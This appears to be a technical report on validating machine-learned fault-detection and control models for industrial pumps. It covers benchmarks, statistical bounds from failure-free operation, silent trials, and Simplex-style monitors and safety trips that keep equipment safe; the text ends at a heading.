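An average over sites can hide a failure at one of them. If the model detects 95% of bearing faults at each of 19 sites and 40% at the twentieth, the average is still 92%. The company should report the result for each site, pump type and fault type, and use that result to decide whether to approve the model for that group. It should also report how many faults each group had. Two faults at a site can only produce a score of 0%, 50% or 100%, so the worst score among many small groups may be due to chance.

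In the Ottawa results, faults in the cage, which keeps the balls apart, were much harder to detect than other faults. To catch 90% of cage faults, the best network also flagged 46% of the recordings without one, compared with 7% to 9% for faults in the inner ring, outer ring or balls. The overall score of 93% doesn't show this difference. An owner could reasonably approve the network for the other three types of fault and keep inspecting cages by hand.

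The second comparison is with a very simple method, which for the pumps could be the fixed alarm limits the company already uses or a program that always reports "healthy". A conventional model that needs little computing power is also worth including. On new bearings from Case Western, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) scored 84% using standard vibration measures, while the best neural network scored 75%.

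### The CARE wind-turbine benchmark

Laboratory bearings have faults that researchers made or provoked. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) provides an unusually detailed public test for faults in working machines, using data from 36 wind turbines at one wind farm in Portugal and two off the German coast. Of its 95 data sets, 44 contain a labelled anomaly leading up to a fault, and 51 show normal operation. Each has a year of ten-minute readings for training, followed by 4 to 98 days for testing.

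CARE stands for coverage, accuracy, reliability and earliness, which are the four parts of its score. Coverage and reliability both use the measure

$$F_{1/2} = \frac{1.25\,TP}{1.25\,TP + 0.25\,FN + FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FN$ the number of misses and $FP$ the number of false alarms. One false alarm counts as much as four misses.

- **Coverage** applies this measure to individual readings before a fault. It ignores readings for which the turbine already reports an abnormal status, since the operator knows about those.
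- **Accuracy** is the share of readings in the normal data sets that the model leaves unflagged.
- **Reliability** applies the measure to whole events. A counter rises by one for each flagged reading and falls by one for each unflagged reading, and the model raises an alarm when the counter reaches 72. That takes at least 12 hours.
- **Earliness** gives full credit for readings flagged in the first half of the period before a fault. The credit then shrinks to zero by the time of the fault.

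The final score counts accuracy twice:

$$\text{CARE} = \frac{\text{coverage} + \text{earliness} + \text{reliability} + 2 \times \text{accuracy}}{5}.$$

There are two exceptions. A model that flags nothing scores zero, and a model with accuracy below 0.5 receives its accuracy as the final score, so a model that flags everything also scores zero.

Flagging readings at random scored 0.5. An isolation forest, a common method that looks for readings easy to separate from the rest, did no better because it flagged too much normal operation. An autoencoder scored 0.66. It recognised normal operation well and had few false events, but flagged a rather small share of the readings before faults.

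The score of 0.66 is modest, because a program that flagged only one reading in the whole benchmark would avoid the zero rule and score about 0.4, almost entirely from accuracy. Gück and colleagues chose the limit of 72 to suit these 95 data sets, so another collection might need a different limit. The weights reflect wind-farm operators' dislike of false alarms. A company running a pump that cools a reactor would probably want to penalize misses more heavily.

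CARE trains each model on one year of a turbine's data and tests it on later dates from the same turbine, so it does not test unseen machines. This suits an owner who can wait a year before relying on a model. Someone could use the same data to hold out turbines within a farm, since the labels show which data sets come from the same turbine. Holding out a whole farm would be harder, because the three farms provide different numbers of sensors (54, 63 and 238) and most of the sensor names have been removed.

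### A driver model that lost to the last pose

*DriveMotion* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is not enough to hold out individuals from one fleet. The researchers trained models to forecast a driver's pose four seconds ahead from eight seconds of the driver's movement. Such forecasts might help a car judge whether a driver is distracted or ready to take over.

Most of the data came from 301 drivers whose vehicles all had the same kind of camera in the same position. The rest included videos that 58 drivers filmed themselves, with cameras in many positions. The test drivers did not appear in the training data. The baseline predicts that the driver will not move. Errors are in hundredths of the driver's shoulder width.

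| Forecast | Fleet cameras | Web videos |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last pose | 7.14 | 13.59 |
| Model trained on the fleet | 6.04 | 19.68 |
| Model trained on the fleet and web videos | 6.13 | 12.18 |

On new drivers from the fleet, the fleet-trained model beat the baseline, a forecast that needs no training, by 15%. On the web videos, its error was 45% higher than the baseline's, a failure that testing only on new fleet drivers would not have revealed. The web videos were harder for every method, but that does not explain why the model did worse than the baseline. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned features tied to the fleet's camera position.

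Adding web videos to the training data fixed most of the problem and barely hurt performance on the fleet. The test videos came from the same collection as the web training videos, though from different creators, so the 12.18 result does not measure how well the model would do with a third kind of camera. For the models studied, more varied training data helped far more with the new viewpoints than a larger network did.

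Drivers sit nearly still most of the time, so the averages don't show that the best model beat the baseline by more when drivers moved. In the stiller half of all the test clips, fleet and web together, the model's error was 4.79, against 4.89 for the baseline. In the most active quarter, it was 17.45 against 19.91. A pump also runs normally for long periods, so the company should report results separately for the hours when something changes.

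### Methods meant to work on new machines

If the pump model does badly at the held-out sites, the supplier may offer a method designed to generalise. Several such methods exist, and most have good published results, but the company needs to check whether those results came from machines that were absent from the training data.

#### Adapting to the new machine

Domain adaptation takes readings from the new setting, usually without fault labels, and aligns them with the training data. Domain generalisation uses no readings from the new setting. It trains a model on data from several other settings and tries to keep only the features that work in all of them. Vieira and colleagues cite a review showing that many bearing studies define a "domain" as a combination of speed and load. A model can therefore transfer successfully between domains without being tested on a second bearing.

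Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, tested domain generalisation on one gearbox rig. With changing load, their model identified the fault every time. With changing speed, it identified a broken tooth 80% of the time, or 95% after they replaced and retrained its final stage. This is evidence that speed is harder to handle than load, since speed changes the frequencies in the vibration, but the results don't show how the model would perform on a second gearbox. In the study by Goodarzi and colleagues described earlier, models trained on three devices fell to nearly random accuracy on a fourth.

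In maintenance, adaptation can also make healthy machines look faulty to the model. If half the training examples come from faulty pumps but nearly all the pumps at a new site are healthy, a method that forces the two sets of readings to look alike may push readings from some healthy pumps towards those from faulty ones.

In *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines*, Roelofs, Gück and Faulstich (2024) trained an autoencoder on a year of data from one turbine, then tuned it with one to three months of data from another turbine in the same farm. The tuned models did about as well as models trained on a full year of the second turbine's data. Adjusting only the alarm threshold was often enough.

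The team mainly tested whether the models flagged periods when the turbine was not operating normally, which is easier than predicting a fault. It also looked at three real failures. The tuned models detected all three, but detected one later than the model with a full year of data did. Neither set of tests covered a move to a different wind farm.

Training on several turbines did not help, which seems to contradict the bearing results. The extra turbines probably added little variety because turbines in one farm are nearly identical and share the same weather. For the pump company, ten more pumps from a site already in the training data may help less than one pump from a new site. A month of tuning data also has to come from a healthy pump, because if the pump arrives with a worn bearing, the model will learn the wear as normal.

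#### Adding physics

Physics-informed models combine data with known physical laws. Engineers can add simulated examples to the training data, build a law into the model's structure, penalise predictions that break it, or run a physical model alongside the learned one. A pump's power draw varies roughly with the cube of its speed, so a healthy pump at 80% speed should draw about half its full-speed power. A model that uses this rule does not need examples at every speed. The rule is less accurate where the pump has to lift water to a fixed height, so engineers would have to check it at each site.

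*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies of physics-informed models. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional methods, but only a minority compared the model with an identical one that lacked the physics. Most evidence of generalisation came from conditions within the range of the training data. Braun and colleagues write that studies almost never set out to test models on truly new conditions, environments or machines, and that the claim that these models generalise remains largely unsupported.

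In one of the 212 studies reviewed, a model that combined a diesel-engine simulation with a neural network coped better with engine speeds outside its training data than the network alone. That result came from a test bench, and none of the studies demonstrated use in daily operation. About half of them concerned lithium-ion batteries or bearings. Pumps were among the few other machines that at least five studies covered.

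The physical part of a model can also leak test data into training. Braun and colleagues found a study whose authors fitted the constants in two laws of metal fatigue to the complete data set before dividing it into training and test data. The physical part had already used the test data, which gave the model an unfair advantage over models without physics. The pump supplier would make the same mistake if it fitted a pump's efficiency curve to readings from the test pumps.

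#### Pretraining on many machines

Pretrained models learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled data before engineers adapt them to a particular task. In *FreqCondNorm*, Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026) pretrained a model on public data from bearings, gearboxes and jet engines, with sampling rates from one reading per operating cycle to almost 100,000 a second. They then repeated the pretraining, leaving out one data set each time, and tested the model on the omitted data set without training the network further.

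| Data set left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MFPT bearings | 82.1% |
| Case Western bearings | 24.7% |
| A gearbox | 9.9% |

Raounak and colleagues conclude that the model transfers within a family of machines but not between families. The gearbox result fits this conclusion, but the Case Western result does not, because that data also comes from bearings. The MFPT result would be easier to interpret alongside the score from always guessing the most common class. Pretraining did not help predict remaining useful life either. On both data sets, the model's average error was larger than that of a small network trained from scratch.

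When the training data included Case Western recordings, the same design reached 99.2% accuracy. Raounak and colleagues describe that split as free of leakage because it separates recordings, but Case Western recorded each damaged bearing at several loads, so the same bearing may have appeared in both the training and test data. The 24.7% figure is more relevant to a pump company that wants to use a model at a newly bought site.

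## How much trouble-free operation proves

A supplier may also cite its model's service record, for example four months on 1,000 pumps without a dangerous failure. Such a record covers far more hours than most tests on held-out pumps, but its strength as evidence depends on the conditions during those hours and on whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the model causes dangerous failures at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per pump-hour. A dangerous failure here might mean slowing a pump so far that the equipment it cools overheats. If failures occur independently, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The company can rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out is given by

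$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

After $T$ hours of operation without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such failures is about $3/T$. To show that the model causes no more than one dangerous failure per million hours, the company therefore needs about 3 million hours without one, which 1,000 pumps running continuously supply in 125 days. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/T$, so the company would then need about 4.7 million hours in total. The 95% describes how strict the test is, not the probability that the model meets the target. A model with a true rate of exactly one dangerous failure per million hours would still pass the failure-free test one time in 20.

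IEC 61508 defines its safety integrity levels with limits of this kind. The limits are on failures per hour for functions that operate continuously or often, and on the probability of failing when needed for functions that are needed no more than about once a year. The table also shows how much failure-free operation would be required as evidence for each limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running with 1,000 machines | Chance of failing when needed | Clean demands |
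|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 12.5 days | Below 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 125 days | Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3.4 years | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34 years | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Meeting the numerical target for a safety integrity level (SIL) is not enough to earn that level, because IEC 61508 also covers how engineers design and check the function. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at SIL 4, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

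The company has to choose the right column for each type of failure. Every hour of operation tests whether the model will wrongly slow a pump, but the model can only be tested for missed bearing faults when a bearing is faulty. With two bearing faults a month, the fleet has about eight in 125 days. If the model caught all eight, it could still be missing up to 31% of such faults. To show a miss rate below 10%, it would have to catch 29 in a row, which would take more than 14 months.

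### Hours in the conditions that matter

The bound assumes a constant failure rate, but a learned model's error rate changes with conditions. If only a tenth of the 3 million hours were in freezing weather, the limit for freezing weather is based on 300,000 hours and is ten failures per million hours instead of one. The overall limit still holds if the mix of weather stays the same, but nearly all the failures it allows could occur in the cold.

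Software engineers describe such a mixture with an operational profile, which *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines as a quantitative characterisation of how a system will be used. Musa's (1999) slides on the method list a telephone system's operations with their probabilities, such as 0.15 for handling a fax call. If testers choose cases in these proportions, the failure rate they measure should resemble the one users will experience. For the pumps, the profile would list running conditions, as in this invented example.

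| Condition | Share of past hours | Clean hours | 95% limit, failures per million hours | Share at a new northern site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above freezing, steady speed | 85% | 2,550,000 | 1.2 | 45% |
| Above freezing, changing speed | 5% | 150,000 | 20 | 5% |
| Freezing, steady speed | 9.9% | 297,000 | 10 | 45% |
| Freezing, changing speed | 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

The last row covers an average of three hours per pump. The company has almost no evidence about that condition and should keep it outside the operating envelope until it has more.

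*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) reports a similar gap in a model that detects people in driving images. The model found 65% of people across the whole test set but only five of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk, a sample too small for a precise estimate. The paper's method makes a separate estimate for each situation, then weights each one by how often that situation occurs. The resulting average was the same as the pooled one, but with 15 to 25 times as much uncertainty, depending on the type of object. Much of that increase comes from the method itself, because every situation starts with its own allowance for ignorance, so splitting the data further would raise the total. The separate estimates are more useful than the average because they show engineers where to collect data or restrict the model.

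### One model on a thousand pumps

Adding up the fleet's hours treats each pump-hour as a separate test. This is fairly reasonable for bearings, which mostly wear independently of one another, but much less so for the model, because readings that cause an error on one pump will cause the same error on every other pump that produces them.

A flooded room or a bad batch of grease can disable several machines at once. Reliability engineers call such events common-cause failures, and they often estimate the share of failures with a shared cause, called the beta factor. Suppose a main pump and its standby each fail to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about one time in 1,000. When one model controls both pumps and is wrong about the weather, the beta factor could be close to 100%, and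 the standby would then add almost no protection against that error.

The same problem affects the service record. Suppose that unusual weather makes the model slow all 1,000 pumps dangerously once every two years on average. There is an 84% chance that this doesn't happen in a given 125 days, so the company would probably collect its 3 million clean hours. But in the long run the model would cause 57 dangerous failures per million pump-hours, against a supposed limit of one. For events that affect the whole fleet, the company has only 125 days of evidence, which cannot rule out an average of one event every 42 days. If the weather differs between sites, the amount of evidence is between 125 days and the full 342 pump-years.

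Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two numbers, the overall chance of failure $x$ and the chance $r$ that one failure follows another. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-r)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

A system that fails on 1% of demands has about one chance in 23,000 of handling 1,000 demands without a failure, if the failures are independent. If 99% of failures are immediately followed by another, the chance is about 90%. A pump model that works until the river warms, and then fails for weeks, could behave like this.

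Buying a second model from another supplier helps less than it might seem to, because the two models may fail together. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate the failure rate of a system in which three programs vote, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If the errors are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing each hour. Without that assumption, the hourly chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

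Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer, which is one reason separately developed programs can fail on the same inputs. Two pump models trained on data with no heatwaves would probably both have trouble during the same heatwave, even if their suppliers had never met.

### How far testing can go

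Both 1993 papers argue that testing alone cannot demonstrate very high reliability. Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000.

Fixing each error as it appears brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability, because common errors tend to show up first and rare ones take longer and longer to find. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

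Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions slowly but can be tested quickly. A pump model that decides once a day is one example, since a computer could run through a century of its decisions in minutes. But nobody has a century of recorded readings to test it on, and simulated readings would show only how the model handles the simulation.

Littlewood and Strigini also turn a clean record into a forecast. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

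$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

There is therefore an even chance of getting through another period as long as the first without a failure. After 3 million clean pump-hours, the chance of no failure stays at or above 90% for only the next 333,000 pump-hours, or about two weeks for the whole fleet. A company that wants the same confidence over a longer period needs some other reason to trust the model.

This is a reason to start small. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests may support a prediction for the first few aircraft of a type over six months, though they cannot support one for the type's whole life. The service of those first aircraft then becomes evidence for a larger fleet over the next six months. The pump company could similarly give the model control of 20 pumps before 100, choosing them from several sites so that the trial covers more kinds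 of weather and equipment.

The classic limits on what trouble-free operation can prove matter less for most of the fleet than for the reactor. Ignoring failures with shared causes, 1,000 pumps can accumulate enough hours to demonstrate a target of one dangerous failure per million hours. A model that decided when to trip the reactor would need 3,000 successful trips in realistic conditions to demonstrate SIL 3, and no plant will ever supply that many. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software to that degree. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

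### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine a service record with earlier evidence, such as the results of design checks. But a record without failures contains so little information that the starting assumptions can determine the result. To address this, an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference states only a few beliefs and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

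Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor is $\theta$ confident, before any road tests, that the chance of a fatal failure per mile is at most $\varepsilon$. After $n$ miles without one, the assessor's confidence that the chance is no worse than a less strict limit $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

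The formula is pessimistic because it treats a good car as only just meeting $\varepsilon$ and a bad car as only just missing $p$, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's fatality rate is no worse than a human driver's. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver would need 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. With the same prior beliefs about the pumps and a target of one failure per million hours, the fleet would need 31 days without a failure at 90% confidence or 216 days at 10%, compared with 125 days under the classical method.

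The saving depends on having good reasons for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence partly on simple safety systems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A fixed rule that keeps every pump above a minimum flow could give the company such evidence. A supplier's good score on held-out pumps is weaker evidence because the test data may have the same gaps as the training data.

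*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how this approach can still give false confidence. Its example is a safety monitor that can either brake needlessly or fail to brake. If the log omits the type of failure, an analysis that combines the two types can greatly underestimate how much trouble-free operation the monitor needs to regain the assessor's trust. In one comparison, an analysis that separated the types required about 1,000 times as much. The pump company should therefore keep separate records of needless stops and missed faults from the first day.

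They also find that when the assessor doubts that failures are independent, confidence at first rises as the failure-free record gets longer, but eventually falls towards zero. This is because the most pessimistic explanation for the record becomes a long spell of easy conditions. To rule out that explanation, the company needs evidence from difficult conditions, which more hours of ordinary operation do not provide.

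### When "proven in use" survives a change

Engineers call equipment "proven in use" when they rely on its service record as evidence that it is safe enough. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, both allow this argument. For the pump model, the argument requires a fixed version, known conditions and a reliable way of noticing failures. If any of these changes, the earlier operating hours may be weaker evidence of safety, or no evidence at all.

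A change of site is the easier case. Suppose the model's failure rate in each condition is the same at the old and new sites, and only the mixture differs. If condition $c$ made up a share $p(c)$ of the old hours and will make up $q(c)$ of the new ones, the 95% limit at the new site is at most

$$\frac{3}{T}\times\max_c\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}.$$

At the northern site in the table above, pumps change speed in freezing weather 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, a ratio of 50, so the limit rises from one to 50 failures per million hours. Most of the increase comes from that 5% of the time. If the company bars the model from controlling pumps in that condition, the largest remaining ratio is about five. For a condition with no past hours, the ratio is infinite and the old record gives no limit. The formula also fails if the new site has different motors, because the model may then behave differently in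 the same weather.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to give old evidence partial credit when the new conditions might be worse. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer, with 90% confidence that summer is at least as safe. A thousand trouble-free driving scenarios in winter then replace about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the remaining 10% doubt about summer. The ratio depends on numbers chosen for illustration, so the pump company could use the method but not the ratio.

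New software is harder to prove safe, because a correction can introduce an error worse than the one it removed. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much extra driving even a small doubt about a new version requires, using a car whose old version has driven 69 million trouble-free miles. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving to support the same claim. At 99% confidence, it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. That is more than the 69 million the old version needed, because the old version started with strong evidence that it met its design goal, while the new one has only the comparison with the old.

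A company therefore cannot simply count an old pump model's trouble-free hours as evidence that a retrained one is safe. Those hours are much stronger evidence if an update, such as a new screen layout, leaves the model unchanged and the company gets identical outputs when it replays old readings through both versions of the software. Even then, it has to check that the update has not changed how readings reach the model or how the model's commands reach the pumps.

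### How maintenance hides the evidence

These calculations assume the company knows when the model was wrong, but maintenance makes this hard to know. Suppose the model flags 60 bearings and a crew replaces them all. If no bearing seizes, the model may have prevented 60 breakdowns, or all 60 bearings may have had years of life left. The work orders would look the same in either case. If the supplier then retrains the model with every replacement labelled as a fault, the model will learn to repeat its false alarms.

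Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a car that brakes. A safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers can use data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, but the answer depends on the simulation.

Good maintenance also leaves few failures to learn from. Engineers need data on serious failures to plan maintenance well, but they carry out maintenance to prevent those failures. This is known as Resnikoff's conundrum, after the mathematician Howard Resnikoff. A learned model makes the conundrum worse because it needs examples of failures for both training and testing.

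A clean record can also be partly due to human maintenance. If technicians inspect every pump each month, they may repair faults that the model missed before anything breaks. The record is then evidence about the model and the inspections combined. If the company cuts the inspections because the record looks so good, it no longer has evidence that the way it runs its pumps is safe.

#### Inspecting removed parts

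The cheapest remedy is to open the parts that crews already remove. A technician who does not know whether the model flagged a bearing can examine it for pitting, cracks and discoloured grease, using criteria the company fixed beforehand. If 45 of the 60 flagged bearings are damaged, the estimated share of correct alerts is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 84%. The technician should also check unflagged bearings from scheduled overhauls for missed faults.

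Inspecting a removed bearing shows its damage but not how much longer it would have lasted. To learn that, the company could run some of the removed bearings to failure on a test rig. It could also leave a few flagged pumps running under close watch, if a standby pump is ready and a seized bearing would damage only the pump.

#### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live readings while staff work as usual without seeing its output. Herd and colleagues call this shadow mode and propose using it to build proven-in-use arguments. Because the alerts don't influence repairs, the company can fairly compare the alerts with what technicians find. Existing maintenance still removes some parts before they fail, so the company needs to inspect those parts during the trial.

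A year of silent running would include about 24 bearing faults. If the model caught them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 12%. The year would also cover every season, which a four-month trial would not. Somebody outside the maintenance team should still check the most serious alerts, because it would be wrong to let a dangerous pump fail just to keep the experiment clean. If that person intervenes, the company should record the case separately.

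A silent trial cannot show what happens once the model acts. If the model would have slowed a pump but the pump kept running at full speed, nobody learns how slowing it would have changed the readings. The company has to test that separately on a few pumps, with a technician ready to take over.

#### Seeded faults

Engineers can test for rare faults by damaging parts on purpose and running them on a test rig. They know in advance which faults are present, and they can choose conditions the fleet seldom meets, such as changing speed in freezing weather. Detecting all 29 of 29 seeded faults would put the miss rate for that condition below 10%, provided each fault was in a different bearing.

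The result applies to real faults only if the seeded damage resembles natural wear. A pit cut into a clean bearing may produce a sharper signal than months of gradual damage, so engineers should include worn parts from the field where they can. Engineers also choose how many faults to seed on a rig, so the company has to get the real fault rate from the fleet. If the model misses 10% of faults in freezing conditions on the rig, and the fleet has six faults a year in freezing weather, the company should expect about one missed fault every 20 months.

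## Keeping equipment safe when the model controls it

Silent trials and seeded faults can show that a model usually judges a pump correctly, but they cannot rule out a rare, serious mistake once the model controls the pump. Engineers therefore design the surrounding equipment to limit the damage. Usually, the model may send commands only within fixed limits. An independent monitor measures a safety-related quantity, such as temperature, and if necessary hands control to a simpler controller or a safe stop in time to prevent harm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller can propose any action but controls the equipment only while the monitor allows it.

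### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the best-known version of this design, is older than most learned controllers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to replace control software while a factory keeps running. In one of their anecdotes, researchers had found a better way to run a process, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the code had stopped the whole process.

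Running several copies of the software and having them vote does not solve this problem. If a minority of the copies run the new version, the old copies outvote it, and if a majority run it, a bug in it brings down the system. Simplex instead lets the old and new controllers behave differently, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which keep passengers alive if the cabin loses pressure.

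Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply the design to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. Control works as follows:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. A safety monitor checks the state of the equipment, and sometimes the command too.
3. If the state is safe enough, the command goes to the equipment.
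4. If it is not, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and uses the output of a simple, well-understood one.
5. Once the equipment has recovered, the monitor can give control back.

Returning control to the model needs care because repeated switching between two controllers can make the equipment unstable. One remedy is to use different thresholds for taking control from the model and giving it back. For example, the other controller might take over a pump at 84 °C and return control to the model only below 75 °C.

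"Safe enough" in the third step is stricter than "within limits". *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. A reactor at 89 °C with a limit of 90 °C is within its limit but not recoverable if its temperature will rise another five degrees before the extra cooling takes effect.

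Nesti and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and both times the switch dealt with unsafe behaviour by the neural network. They could calculate the pendulum's recoverable states from equations. The rover's surroundings are harder to describe mathematically, so they used an envelope that can limit its speed and its distance from obstacles. These are laboratory results, so they support the principle but don't provide a failure rate for a plant.

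### Working out when to switch

Suppose that one of the company's pumps cools a chemical reactor that must stay below 90 °C. If the model slows the pump too much, the reactor heats by at most 2 °C a minute. The fallback, a simple controller that runs the pump at full speed, needs three minutes to stop the rise. If $r$ is the fastest heating rate and $t$ is the time the fallback needs, control has to pass at

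$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\text{limit}} - r\,t = 90 - 2 \times 3 = 84\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

The calculation is cautious, because it assumes that the reactor keeps heating at the full rate until the fallback has finished.

Suppose debris fouls the heat exchanger and the reactor can heat by 3 °C a minute. Control then has to pass to the fallback at 81 °C. If nobody changes the old setting, the reactor can reach 93 °C even though the monitor and the fallback both work as designed. Distribution shift can therefore weaken the protection as well as the model, and the same fouling may do both at once. Slow readings and sensor errors reduce the margin further.

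| Conditions | Fastest heating | Time until the rise stops | Control must pass at | Highest temperature if the setting stays at 84 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean heat exchanger | 2 °C a minute | 3 minutes | 84 °C | 90 °C |
| Fouled heat exchanger | 3 °C a minute | 3 minutes | 81 °C | 93 °C |
| Fouled, and the monitor takes one reading a minute | 3 °C a minute | Up to 4 minutes | 78 °C | 96 °C |
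| The same, with a sensor that reads 2 °C low | 3 °C a minute | Up to 4 minutes | 76 °C on the display | 98 °C |

Using the lowest setting all year would keep the model switched off all summer if the reactor normally runs at 77 °C then. The company could instead measure the heating rate regularly and adjust the setting. It would be sensible to let software lower the setting automatically but require an engineer's approval to raise it. Either way, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out, a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers have described the states from which the fallback can recover.

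### Safety instrumented systems

Many hazardous processes have another layer of protection in case the ordinary controls fail. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The reactor trip mentioned earlier is an example. Engineers would build and run it like this:

1. A hazard analysis defines the function, such as "shut down the reactor at 88 °C", and the safety integrity level (SIL) it needs.
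2. Dedicated sensors measure the temperature. There are often three, and the system acts when two agree, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.
3. A simple dedicated computer or a set of relays compares the readings with the limit.
4. A valve or circuit breaker acts. Engineers often choose a valve that a spring closes if the power fails.
5. The reactor stays shut down until a person has found the cause and reset the system.
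6. Technicians test the whole chain at fixed intervals.

Simplex switches to a simpler controller to keep the process running, whereas this system shuts the process down. A plant that uses both needs enough margin between the points at which they act. If the trip is set at 88 °C, Simplex has to take control from the model at 82 °C when the heat exchanger is clean, or 79 °C when it is fouled. Otherwise, the reactor could shut down even if the fallback controller works correctly.

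The tests in the last step matter because a trip can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ and technicians test every $\tau$ years, the average chance that the trip fails when needed is about

$$\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

If a safety system develops an average of one hidden fault per 100 years and is tested yearly, the chance that it fails when needed is 0.5%, which meets the numerical limit for SIL 2. Testing it only every five years raises the chance to 2.5%, which meets only the limit for SIL 1.

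A learned model can increase the risk of an accident without affecting the trip. Suppose the reactor needed its trip once in 20 years before the model took control, and the model's mistakes raise that to once in two years. Accidents in which the trip fails then become about ten times as frequent. The company should therefore count how often the process approaches the trip point, before and after the model takes control.

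### How the protection can fail

The monitor protects the reactor only if it does not fail together with the model. If both use the same thermometer and it reads ten degrees low, the model slows the pump and the monitor does not intervene. This is called a common-cause failure. The remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type and in a different place. Even with its own sensor, a learned monitor can fail together with the model. If the supplier trained both on the same records, neither was trained on examples of a heatwave. Nesti and colleagues note that a neural network can estimate the recoverable states, but advise certifying its behaviour in some way before using it in a monitor.

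The fallback can also fail because nobody uses it. Before the company installs the model, the conventional controller runs the pump all day, so operators soon notice if the controller has a fault. Afterwards it may sit idle for months, and a wrong setting can stay hidden until the fallback is needed. The company could switch each pump to its fallback once a month and measure how long the temperature takes to stop rising. Some tests should take place in warm weather, because a fallback that needs three minutes in March may need five in August.

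*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends choosing random moments, including awkward ones, to withdraw an industrial robot's authority to act, then comparing what the robot does with the approved exit plan. Owners should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motor or valve, since that delay uses up part of the margin.

#### When stopping is dangerous

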